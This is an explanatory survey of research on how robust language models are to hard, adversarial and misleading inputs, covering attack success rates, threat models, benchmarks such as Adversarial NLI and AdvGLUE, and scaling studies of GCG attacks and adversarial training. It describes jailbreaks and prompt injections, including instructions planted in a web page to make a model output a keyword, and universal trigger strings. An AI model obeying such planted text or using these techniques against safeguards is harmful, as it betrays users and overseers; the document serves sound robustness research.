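# How robust large language models are to hard, adversarial and misleading inputs

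## What are hard, adversarial and misleading inputs?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its robustness is how reliably it gives correct and permitted answers when the input is difficult, altered, or written by someone who wants it to fail. Research on robustness began earlier, with programs that label images, and much of its vocabulary still comes from that work.

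*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the stages in which developers build a language model. Pre-training adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until it predicts the next token well across a huge quantity of internet text. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of ideal answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. These later stages account for much of a chatbot's behavior, including its refusals. A reasoning model has further training in working through intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers call the computation it uses to answer inference-time compute.

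Suppose a model reliably answers the following question. A bakery sells 47 loaves on Monday and 38 on Tuesday; how many does it sell in all? The answer is 85. Here are three ways to make the question more troublesome:

- Replace the two numbers with 7,486,927 and 5,938,475. The answer is now 13,425,402 and the sum has more places to slip. This is a hard example, an input that is difficult in itself, whether or not anyone chose it to defeat a model.
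- Keep 47 and 38 and append a run of meaningless punctuation. If someone picked that run because it makes the model answer wrongly, the result is an adversarial example: an input chosen or altered so that a model errs although the correct answer is clear.
- Keep 47 and 38 and add that twelve of Tuesday's loaves were rye. A model that subtracts the twelve has fallen for a misleading query, a readable question worded so that a model answers wrongly. The added sentence is a distractor, meaning text that does not change the correct answer. False premises and changed details can mislead in the same way.

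The categories overlap. A misleading query is also an adversarial example if someone selected it because a model fails on it, and adversarial filtering, which keeps only the items that a chosen model gets wrong, can mix hard questions with misleading ones. But errors on the two kinds of question mean different things. A model that fails on the seven-digit sum may be unable to do the arithmetic, whereas one that correctly answers 85 but gets it wrong when a remark about rye bread is added can do the arithmetic and is failing for some other reason.

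### Where the idea came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a study of image classifiers. They took images that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a different label of their choosing. With changes that a person could hardly see, they got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a whole set of randomly chosen pictures "ostrich". On handwritten digits, their altered images reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise that made the digits barely readable left accuracy at 51%. The altered images also caused errors in networks they had not been designed for. Digits altered to fool one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in another, which made no errors under random noise of greater average size.

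### Why the correct answer must stay the same

With images, a small enough change to the input leaves the correct answer the same. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that digital images often store only 8 bits per pixel. A sensible classifier should therefore not react to a shift below 1/255 of the range, because it is too small for the file to record.

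Larger changes need to be justified, because they can erase what a picture shows. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) mentions earlier work that reported 70% accuracy when an attacker could shift each pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can shift pixels by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and then no classifier can do better than guess. The 70% therefore showed that the attack was weak. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for researchers who test defences, recommends checking that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing at high distortion.

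An image's pixels can be changed too slightly for a person to notice, but text has no equivalent, and even a one-character edit can change the correct answer. Adding a stray comma to "47 + 38" leaves the answer at 85, while adding a zero makes it 427. Some edits leave the correct answer unclear. If the bakery question also said that customers returned twelve of Tuesday's loaves for a refund, a careful person could defend either 85 or 73 as the number of loaves sold. A model that answers 73 has not clearly made a mistake, and a tester who counts it as one is measuring the ambiguity of the question.

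Researchers have two main ways to deal with the risk that an attack changes the correct answer. One is to design the task so that the answer can't change. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave models arithmetic problems with an instruction to ignore everything inside a marked span, and let the attacker write only inside that span. The other is to check by hand, as Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) did in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* with random samples from the tasks where the design gave no guarantee.

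Tests that change a detail in a familiar question are a special case because the change often alters the correct answer. The tester then has to work out the new answer and grade against it.

### Average error and worst-case error

Write f for the model, x for an input, y for its correct answer, and L for a loss that measures how wrong a response is. In the simplest version L is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If E denotes the average over the questions in a test, the ordinary measure of error is

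average error = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

With this loss, clean accuracy (the share of ordinary, unaltered inputs that a model answers correctly) is one minus the average error. Now let T be the set of changes that an attacker may make, all of which leave y alone, and let t be one of them:

worst-case error = E[ max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ]

The second quantity differs from the first only by adding a maximum. For each question, the attacker tries every allowed change and keeps the most damaging one, so a question counts as right only if the model answers correctly under all of them. Ordinary training optimizes the first quantity, while adversarial training, which uses attacked inputs paired with the correct responses, optimizes the second.

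The two can lie very far apart. Take 100 questions, each in 20 allowed versions, one of which is the original wording:

| Questions | Number | Right as first worded? | Right in all 20 versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in every version | 5 | No | No |
| Wrong in one altered version only | 85 | Yes | No |
| Right in every version | 10 | Yes | Yes |

Clean accuracy is 95%, but worst-case accuracy is 10%, because an attacker needs only one failing version of each question. A tester who drew versions at random would notice very little of this drop, since the model gets 1,815 of the 2,000 versions right, or about 91%.

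Mądry and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy on unaltered images. Its accuracy fell to 6.4% under an attack that takes little compute, calculating just one adjustment per image.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why random testing misses so many errors. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of n inputs by a weight of average size m and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the harmful direction changes the total by ε × m × n. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, so on average the total doesn't change. Training on random noise barely helped. Networks trained on randomly disturbed digits still misread 86% to 90% of the adversarial ones, compared with 89% for a network without that training.

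### Counting successful attacks

Most papers on language models report an attack success rate. Howe and colleagues define it for classification tasks in a way that carries over to other tasks:

attack success rate = (inputs right before the attack and wrong after it) ÷ (inputs right before the attack)

For the 100 questions above, this is 85 ÷ 95, or 89%. The fraction leaves out the five questions that the model got wrong before the attack, because including them would make it unclear whether a mistake came from the attack or from a lack of ability. This matters a lot for weak models. On one of the tasks in the same study, judging which of two replies is more helpful, the smallest model was right only about 61% of the time without an attack. If its ordinary mistakes were counted, the attack success rate would be about 39% even when there was no attack.

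Because the attack success rate excludes questions the model already got wrong, it doesn't show how accurate the model was before the attack. A model with 20% clean accuracy and a 10% attack success rate looks more robust than one with 95% and 50%, but under attack the first gets 18% of questions right and the second 47.5%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends reporting clean accuracy as well.

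Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker's goal. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, from targeted ones, which aim for a particular wrong answer. One goal that Zaremba and colleagues gave their attackers was to make the model output 42 whatever the sum. If a model wrongly answers 86 to the bakery question, an untargeted attack has succeeded but one aiming for 42 has failed.

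### Who the attacker is

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker is allowed to change. A success rate means very little without a threat model, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing rates across different threat models.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how each part of the input affects the output. One kind of black-box attacker can only send inputs, but sees the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs. Another sees only the finished text, as most people using a commercial chatbot do. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*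 (2025) adds a "no-box" attacker with no direct access, who would have to build an attack on another model and hope that it transfers, as the altered digits of Szegedy and colleagues did.

White-box tests, in which the attacker can see the model's parameters, permit the strongest attacks and so measure a defence's robustness most accurately. They can seem unfair to a company that keeps its parameters secret, since black-box tests are closer to what an outsider can do. Both seem worth having, provided the reader knows which kind was used.

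A static attack uses a fixed set of inputs prepared without regard to the system under test, such as a list of distractors that fooled last year's models. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the inputs in response to the system or its defences. If a developer adds a filter that removes remarks about rye bread, a static list of such remarks stops working, but an adaptive attacker can switch to remarks about seeded rolls. Vassilev and colleagues treat adaptive attacks as a kind of white-box attack, since the attacker knows what protections are in place. Attacks on chatbots can be adaptive without being white-box, because a person with no inside knowledge can still read a refusal and try again with different wording. Much red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail in order to test it, works this way.

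The attack budget is the queries, computation or human time that the attacker may spend. Nasr and colleagues note that one widely used automated method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a single string of 20 tokens. A larger budget can lower the measured accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a second digit network on attacked images, and its accuracy was 95.6% against the one-step attack but 89.3% against an attack that took 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points. Any measured figure is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, since a longer search or more attempts might find further failures.

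Researchers disagree about how much computation to allow an attacker. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computation because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware could break it in a day. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* argues that practical limits can be useful because they reflect the resources real attacks require. Assuming ample computation suits a claim that a defence is secure, while practical limits are better for estimating how often it will fail in use.

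### Wrong answers, jailbreaks and prompt injections

The failures described so far have mostly been wrong answers, and answers to arithmetic problems can be checked. Language models can also fail in two other ways that have less to do with getting facts right.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. The user is the attacker, and the model's answer can be accurate and still count as a failure, because the model should not have given it. The correct response is usually a refusal, so Howe and colleagues count only requests that the model refused before the attack, and use another language model to judge whether it complied afterwards. Such judgements are less reliable than checking arithmetic. Zaremba and colleagues found that even human graders often disagreed about whether a reply broke the rules, for example when a request about plagiarism drew an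 answer that might have been only general information. An attacker can also reword a forbidden request until answering it no longer clearly breaks the rules. As with the refunded loaves, the change may then have altered the correct response.

In a prompt injection, someone attacks the user by hiding instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to override what the user asked. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect prompt injection" and use "prompt injection" more broadly. They attribute the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, so that text meant as data can work as a command. It is often easy to check whether an attack succeeded. Zaremba and colleagues gave a model a factual question and a web page that contained the answer, then planted instructions in the page to output a fixed keyword instead. Human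 graders and an automated grader agreed every time on whether the attack had worked.

A good score on a test for one of these failures is weak evidence that a model will avoid the others. For example, a model that refused every request would be immune to jailbreaks but would fail every math word problem.

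## Do large models pass the tests that defeated earlier systems?

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers published tests on which people could answer most of the questions but the best language systems of the time did badly. Large models have since done better, but it is hard to say how much better, because few people still run these tests on new models and the way researchers picked some of the questions makes any later model look better than it is.

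### The tests of 2017 to 2021

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, used questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where the correct answer is always a phrase from the paragraph. They ended each paragraph with a distractor, an added sentence that resembled an answer but was about something else. For a question about the year the Mill Street bakery opened, the distractor might give the year the Hill Street pharmacy opened. Software drafted the distractors, and paid workers corrected the grammar and threw out any that contradicted the right answer. Jia and Liang then tried up to five of them on the system being tested and kept the most damaging one.

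Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, with 100 for a perfect match. The average for sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In 96.6% of the failures by the four systems they examined closely, the answer was a phrase from the distractor. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because five versions of each question gave them five chances to make a mistake. They scored 89.2 with one distractor picked at random.

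Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, measured which words in a question most influenced a system's answer. The most influential words were often the least informative. One system that answered questions about pictures kept more than half of its accuracy after they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, and 44% with no question at all. They then attached content-free phrases, such as a request for a brief answer, to complete questions. Each of three phrases cut accuracy roughly in half. When they counted a question as right only if the system answered it correctly with all three, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 19%. Three equally empty phrases, made of words with little influence on the system, lowered it only to 46.9%. Content-free phrases also reduced the accuracy of a system that answered questions about tables from 33.5% to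 3.3%.

These attacks changed one paragraph or question at a time. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings that would work on any input. One of their targets was natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. When the statement did follow, putting a single word in front of it cut accuracy from about 90% to under 1%. They had searched for the word using the parameters of two systems, but a third system not used in the search lost just as much accuracy. They attribute this to the training data, in which some words appear with particular labels far more often than they should, so systems trained on the same data learned the same shortcut.

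The last two tests used adversarial filtering on a large scale. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write inference problems that a model would get wrong. A writer received a passage and a label, wrote a statement to fit the label, and saw the model's answer. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. The test sets included only problems that the model got wrong and whose labels other people then confirmed. The first round used BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, and the next two used RoBERTa, a stronger successor that Nie and colleagues had also trained on problems from the earlier rounds. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa still scored only 44.4% on the third test set, where guessing gives 33%.

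*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a test made by applying 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. The changes included misspellings, swapped synonyms, rearranged sentences and irrelevant web links. The test also includes some hand-written problems from Adversarial NLI. Machine-made items were kept only if they fooled three models built on BERT and RoBERTa and at least four out of five people gave them their original label.

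About 90% of the machine-made items for AdvGLUE failed to qualify. The paper's abstract attributes this to attacks that changed the meaning or confused people too, but its detailed breakdown shows that the main cause was an earlier automatic filter, which removed 60% to 80% of the items because they did not fool all three models or altered too many words. The best model on AdvGLUE, DeBERTa, scored 60.9, compared with 92.7 on ordinary GLUE. Doing well on ordinary sentences did not guarantee doing well on altered ones, since ELECTRA had the highest GLUE score, 93.2, but scored only 41.7 on AdvGLUE.

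### ChatGPT and its successors

In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested the February 13, 2023 version of ChatGPT and nine other models on AdvGLUE and the third round of Adversarial NLI, without giving any of them examples to learn from. ChatGPT made the fewest errors on each of the six tasks.

| Task | Items | ChatGPT's errors | Errors of the next best model |
|---|---|---|---|
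| Is a film review positive? | 148 | 39.9% | 40.5% (Flan-T5) |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 78 | 18.0% | 28.2% (text-davinci-002) |
| Inference, mixed kinds of text | 121 | 32.2% | 44.6% (text-davinci-003) |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 148 | 34.5% | 38.5% (text-davinci-003) |
| Inference, news and Wikipedia | 81 | 24.7% | 34.6% (text-davinci-003) |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 1,200 | 55.3% | 57.7% (BART) |

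In the first row, ChatGPT got 59 of the 148 reviews wrong and Flan-T5 got 60 wrong. The margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so a one-review lead doesn't show that ChatGPT is better. The leads on duplicate questions and mixed inference are larger, but those samples are also small.

Wang, Hu and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but they look more like plain error rates. The AdvGLUE percentages correspond to whole numbers of errors out of all the items (59 of 148, 14 of 78, 39 of 121), including any that ChatGPT would have got wrong without the alterations. Adversarial NLI has no unaltered version to compare against, since people wrote its problems from scratch. The comparison therefore measures how often ChatGPT was right on these items and can't separate robustness from general ability.

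Some of the models that ChatGPT outperformed were also weak. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and BLOOM, with 176 billion, have identical error rates on all six tasks. Both probably gave the same label to nearly every item instead of doing the task, so ChatGPT did better by following the instructions.

ChatGPT answered 44.7% of the Adversarial NLI problems correctly, about the same as the 44.4% that RoBERTa reached in 2019. RoBERTa had needed special training on that test's own problems, and ChatGPT had none, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows. This is real progress in generality, but ChatGPT still got more than half of the problems wrong.

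*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, is better designed for this purpose because it reports each model's clean accuracy, on the original GLUE sentences, beside its accuracy on the altered ones. Clean accuracy had already mattered for the distractor test. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) describes a BERT model that beat its rivals on Jia and Liang's paragraphs, and attributes this largely to the model's better performance on ordinary paragraphs.

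Robustness has not improved steadily with later releases. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023, since extended to newer models) tested successive versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, up to GPT-4o and Qwen 3. It used smaller stand-in models to alter instructions and questions in order to test for wrong classifications, ran jailbreaks, and checked whether a model could tell a correct answer from an invented one. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were somewhat more robust overall than GPT-3.5. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor but did worse on the other two tests. Many upgrades of Llama and Qwen brought no gain.

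Developers have moved on to harder exams, and the frontier models of 2026 seem to have no published scores on any of the five older tests. These models would probably do much better than ChatGPT did in 2023, since they read and reason far better, but that is an extrapolation.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known of these exams is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025), a collection of expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Phan and colleagues used adversarial filtering from the start, requiring contributors to try each question on several leading models. A question with one exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Human experts then reviewed the remaining questions.

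Phan and colleagues report a best score of 13.4% on the questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam. By September 2026 the best score had reached 61.4%, according to Wikipedia's article of the same name, which collects results from other sources. A model with that score correctly answers many questions that every model in the original screening missed.

Most of these questions are hard examples, which call for specialist knowledge or long derivations and are not meant to mislead. Nobody added distractors to the exam or revised its questions in response to the newer models' answers, so a model that scores 61.4% might still subtract the rye loaves from the bakery's total. The rise from 13.4% to 61.4% is good evidence that models have become much better at difficult academic questions, but weak evidence that they are robust.

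### What filtering does to the scores

Adversarial filtering also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of questions correctly, and their errors are independent. A tester gives A 1,000 questions and keeps only the 200 it misses. A scores 0% on those 200, while B still scores 80%, because its errors don't depend on A's. B appears to have solved a test that defeated A, although neither model is better than the other.

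Real models tend to miss the same questions, which shrinks the gap. Let r be the correlation between the two models' errors, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. When both models are 80% accurate overall,

B's score on A's failures = 0.8 × (1 − r)

At r = 0.5, B misses 120 of A's 200 failures and scores 40% on them. At r = 0.9 it scores 8%, and at r = 1 it scores zero, like A. So B's score on A's failures can be anything from 0% to 80% while its overall accuracy stays at 80%.

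The distortion can even reverse a ranking. Suppose model C is 95% accurate overall and all 50 of its errors are on questions that A also missed, as might happen if C is an improved version of A. C then gets 150 of the 200 filtered questions right, or 75%, while B scores 80% despite being wrong four times as often on the full set.

In Adversarial NLI, whichever of BERT and RoBERTa the test writers had been trying to fool scored lower. BERT scored 0.0% on the first test set because that set contained only examples it had got wrong, while RoBERTa, trained on the same ordinary data, scored 47.6%. In the later rounds the writers targeted RoBERTa models, which scored 19.3% on the second test set and 20.4% on the third, while the original BERT scored 28.9% and 28.8%. The targeted RoBERTa models scored above zero because each attempt faced one model picked at random from several. On ordinary inference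 problems RoBERTa was better than BERT, at about 91% against 87%.

All four of those later scores are below the 33% expected from guessing. If BERT's errors had been independent of RoBERTa's, BERT should have come much closer to its usual accuracy. Nie and colleagues conclude that the writers found weaknesses common to this whole class of models. Some of the shared failure may also have occurred because the problems were harder, as people trying to beat a model probably write harder problems than usual.

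Nie and colleagues also recorded how often writers managed to fool the model, which is a less distorted measure. Confirmed errors made up 18.3% of the problems written against BERT in the first round and 8.1% of those written against RoBERTa in the second, and the average time needed to find one rose from 199 to 355 seconds. So RoBERTa was harder to fool, even though it did worse than BERT on the resulting test. The two rounds used different passages and allowed different numbers of attempts, so the size of the difference is only approximate.

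Filtering a test against one company's model puts that model at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intends it. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) edited 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and ran them on three open models of similar size. Ordinary attacks lowered the three models' accuracy by amounts that rarely differed by more than five percentage points. When the researchers kept only the edits that made a chosen model fail and left the others correct, they could change the models' ranking.

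This problem affects Humanity's Last Exam less because its contributors screened each question against several models. If those models' errors had been independent, the surviving questions would have been no harder than usual for other models. The best score was 13.4%, which suggests that the questions were hard for nearly every model of the time, so selection alone can't explain the later rise in scores.

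### Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

A model can also do well on an old test because its training text included the answers. Developers collect that text from the internet, where published tests are available. If a model would get 60% of a test right without memorization but has memorized the answers to 30% of the items, its score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%.

AdvGLUE's main test set was kept secret to protect the answers, and researchers had to upload a model to have it scored. Outsiders can't upload ChatGPT, so Wang, Hu and colleagues had to use the smaller public set, which explains their samples of 78 to 148 items. They worried that ChatGPT might have trained on tests published before 2022, and for another part of their study they chose data released in 2022. AdvGLUE and Adversarial NLI are both older. Training on them would have raised ChatGPT's scores, so its true error rates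 may have been higher than those reported.

To look for test questions that leaked into a model's training data, researchers can write new questions of the same kind or change details in the old ones so that a memorized answer is wrong.

Wrong answer keys usually lower scores, and adversarial filtering makes them a larger share of the test by keeping the questions a model fails. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and a model answers 90% of the other 980 correctly. It fails the remaining 98. If it gives the true answer to all 20 faulty questions, the tester marks those wrong too. In a test made of these 118 questions, 17% have wrong keys, up from 2%. A perfect model would score only 83%. A score well above that would be suspicious, because the easiest way for a model to match a wrong key is to have seen it.

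Automatic attacks on text also create wrong labels when they change a sentence's meaning. Wang, Xu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 65.5% of the sentences altered by one attack kept their correct label, so they had five people check each machine-made item. The human checks in Adversarial NLI and the expert reviews for Humanity's Last Exam serve the same purpose, although reviewing expert-level questions is harder than judging whether a film review is positive.

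### Old attacks on new models

Even if their answer keys were perfect and no items had leaked, the older tests would still be limited because their items are static attacks prepared against BERT or even earlier systems. *DecodingTrust* makes this point about AdvGLUE when applying it to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A newer model may pass because it is robust, or because it has different weaknesses from the older systems.

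A model trained on a known attack can pass the test without becoming robust. Jia and Liang retrained one of their systems on paragraphs with distractors, and its F1 under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distractor from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used a different set of false answers, the score fell to 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the system without the extra training. The retrained system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the false answers it had seen most often. Current models' training data includes years of published attacks, so something similar could happen with them on a larger scale.

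The clearest evidence comes from a second attack by Jia and Liang, in which they added ten words that need not form a sentence and chose the words by repeatedly querying the system under test. They then tried the strings tuned to one system on the three others:

| System | F1 without an attack | F1 on strings tuned to a different system | F1 on strings tuned to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, several copies combined | 75.4 | 54.1 | 11.7 |
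| BiDAF, single copy | 75.5 | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| BiDAF, several copies combined | 80.0 | 60.9 | 2.7 |

The middle column shows the results a static test would have given, in which the last system is the most robust of the three. That system was the least robust when the attack targeted each one directly. The distractor sentences, which read as normal English, carried over between systems much better than these strings did, as did the triggers that Wallace and colleagues found. How well an old attack works on a new model therefore depends on whether the model shares the weakness the attack exploits. A model that passes the old test may still be vulnerable to attacks found by searching against it directly.

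## Are bigger models harder to fool?

Current language models score better than the systems of 2017 to 2021, but they differ in training data and safety training as well as size, so the scores don't show how much size contributes. Adding parameters alone seems to help a little, and unreliably. It helps more when developers also train the model on attacks.

The most thorough evidence comes from Howe and colleagues, who compared models that differ in little besides size.

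### How the experiment worked

Howe and colleagues used two families of models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia is a set of ten research models that share a design and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is far more capable, but it comes in fewer sizes and Alibaba has not released its training text. The researchers turned each model into a classifier by replacing the part that picks the next token with one that picks a label, then fine-tuning the result on 20,000 examples. The Pythia classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 classifiers had 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

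The six classification tasks, each with two possible answers, were to decide whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, which of two replies is more helpful, which is more harmless, whether two passwords match, and which of two words is longer. Qwen2.5 did only the first four. The chat versions of Qwen2.5 also did a generation task, which tested whether an attack could get a model to answer a harmful request it had refused.

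Classification is useful for this question because even a tiny model can do it. The smallest Pythia classifier was right about 98% of the time on spam and 86% on film reviews before any attack, so a lack of ability can't explain most of its failures under attack. By contrast, the smallest Qwen2.5 model refused only about 56% of the harmful requests in the generation task before anyone attacked it.

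All three attacks added meaningless tokens to the input, which left the correct answer unchanged:

- The random-token attack added ten tokens chosen at random and tried again if they failed, up to 1,280 times.
- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is a white-box attack that uses the model's parameters to improve ten tokens step by step. It ran for 10 steps on film reviews, spam and passwords, and for 2 steps on the other classification tasks.
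- BEAST added 25 tokens, chosen from the model's outputs without access to its parameters.

Howe and colleagues varied the number of GCG steps so that the attack would neither always succeed nor always fail. Their results therefore allow comparisons between model sizes on the same task, but not between tasks.

### Size without adversarial training

Whether larger models resisted GCG better depended on the task. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word length, size made no difference.

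Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers were also mixed. Bigger ones resisted attacks better on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam and not clearly on helpfulness. The differences between sizes were smaller than in Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of sizes, and suspect that Qwen2.5's very large training set, much of it written by larger models, also contributed.

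Chance explains some of the unevenness. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a preview of the same project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of the Pythia models saved during the last 3% of pre-training. The copies of each model were nearly identical, yet their robustness varied a lot. These differences could outweigh the effect of doubling a model's size, and sometimes that of a tenfold increase. The researchers suggest that training can arrive at many solutions that work equally well on ordinary inputs, only some of which hold up under attack. Since the Pythia project trained each size only once, a few lucky or unlucky runs could distort the trend.

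Three other studies compared models within a family and also found that size gives little assurance:

- *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during its training. They had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The middle one was generally the hardest to fool, and an attack that inserted sentences worked better as the models got bigger.
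- When Dubrovsky and colleagues altered exam questions, smaller models often did as well as larger ones from the same family. In several runs, a Llama model with 11 billion parameters lost much more accuracy than its smaller siblings. The small models had started with almost the same accuracy as the large ones, though, which is unusual and makes these questions a poor test of size.
- *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) kept the text the same but split its words into unusual tokens. On multilingual math problems, the relative loss of accuracy shrank from 14.65% to 10.84% as models grew from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters, with most of the gain coming by 8 billion. Nobody had searched for the most damaging splits, so this measures tolerance of odd input more than resistance to an attacker.

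In the study by Howe and colleagues, robustness rose steadily with size on only one task, refusing harmful requests. They think this is because Alibaba had given the chat models safety training, which larger models make better use of. Their later results fit this explanation, but this task, unlike the others, also required written replies, so the comparison can't show that safety training was the cause.

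### What more computation buys the attacker

The attacker's side of the experiment was much more regular. Whatever the model's size, spending more computation on an attack made it succeed more often, and the increase was smooth. Howe and colleagues describe it with a formula that amounts to

p ÷ (1 − p) = c × Kᵃ

where p is the attack success rate, K is the computation spent on the attack, and c and a are numbers fitted to the results. The left-hand side is the odds of success. If a is 0.5, quadrupling the computation doubles the odds, which raises a 1% success rate to about 2% and a 50% rate to about 67%. A smaller a means that the attacker gets less for the extra effort.

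Howe and colleagues measured K as a fraction of the computation used to pre-train the model, because each step of an attack takes more computation on a larger model. On most tasks, a was smaller for larger models. Exceptions included BEAST against the Pythia spam classifiers and random tokens on word length, where a was larger for larger models, to the attacker's advantage.

In Pythia, attacks on larger models also tended to need more steps. In Qwen2.5, the number of steps was about the same at every size, so attacking a larger model took more compute mainly because running the model did. This still hinders an attacker with limited compute, but it is weaker protection than resisting the attack itself.

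### How adversarial training works

In adversarial training, if someone adds gibberish to a spam email and the classifier lets it through, that email goes into the training set with the label "spam". Howe and colleagues repeated this in rounds:

1. Start with the fine-tuned classifier and an empty pool of attacked examples.
2. Attack 200 examples from the original training set, aiming at the classifier as it is now. Add the results to the pool with their correct labels.
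3. Put together 1,000 training examples. Take up to 800 from the pool and the rest from the 20,000 unaltered examples.
4. Train the classifier on these 1,000 examples and save a copy for testing.
5. Go back to step 2 with a slightly stronger attack.

The first round therefore used 200 attacked examples and 800 ordinary ones. From the fourth round on, each round used 800 attacked examples and 200 ordinary ones. Once the pool held more than 800 examples, the selection favored recent ones and those that were hardest for the classifier.

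Each round needs new attacks because the old ones soon stop fooling the classifier. The attacks also have to get stronger, since an attack of fixed strength eventually yields almost nothing to train on. Howe and colleagues raised GCG from 8 steps to 64 during training. The ordinary examples are included so that the classifier doesn't forget how to recognize spam as it learns to handle gibberish.

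On several tasks, five rounds of training with only 1,000 attacked examples cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. The protection also held when GCG ran for 128 steps, twice as many as in the last round of training.

### Fewer examples, more computation

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, mostly because they started out more robust. Within each family, models of all sizes improved at similar rates, so a large model with an early advantage kept it but didn't extend it.

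Each round costs more on a larger model, however. A common estimate of the computation used in training is

computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Howe and colleagues consistently found that larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach the same target. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters needs eight rounds and one with 12 billion needs only two. If every round uses the same number of tokens, the larger model needs a quarter of the examples but three times the computation. Finding the attacks also takes more computation with a larger model, because the search has to run the model too.

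Which of these matters more depends on where the attacks come from. If people write them by hand, examples are hard to get in large numbers, and Howe and colleagues wrote in their 2024 preview that the advantage of bigger models in this case "appears to be profound". If a program can produce as many attacks as needed, training a smaller classifier for longer may be the better choice.

### Attacks that were missing from the training

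A developer can't train on every attack in advance, so it matters whether the protection carries over to new ones. Howe and colleagues tested this by changing both the attack method and the position of the added text.

Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. Training against a weak attack gave much less protection against a strong one. Training on random tokens lowered GCG's success rate against the small Pythia models only from above 95% to below 75%, and the large models improved even less.

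The 2024 preview had reported the opposite, that only the larger models benefited from training on random tokens. The preview tested its models against 10 steps of GCG, whereas the later study used up to 128, which may explain the reversal. Neither result is a safe basis for predicting what a much larger model would do.

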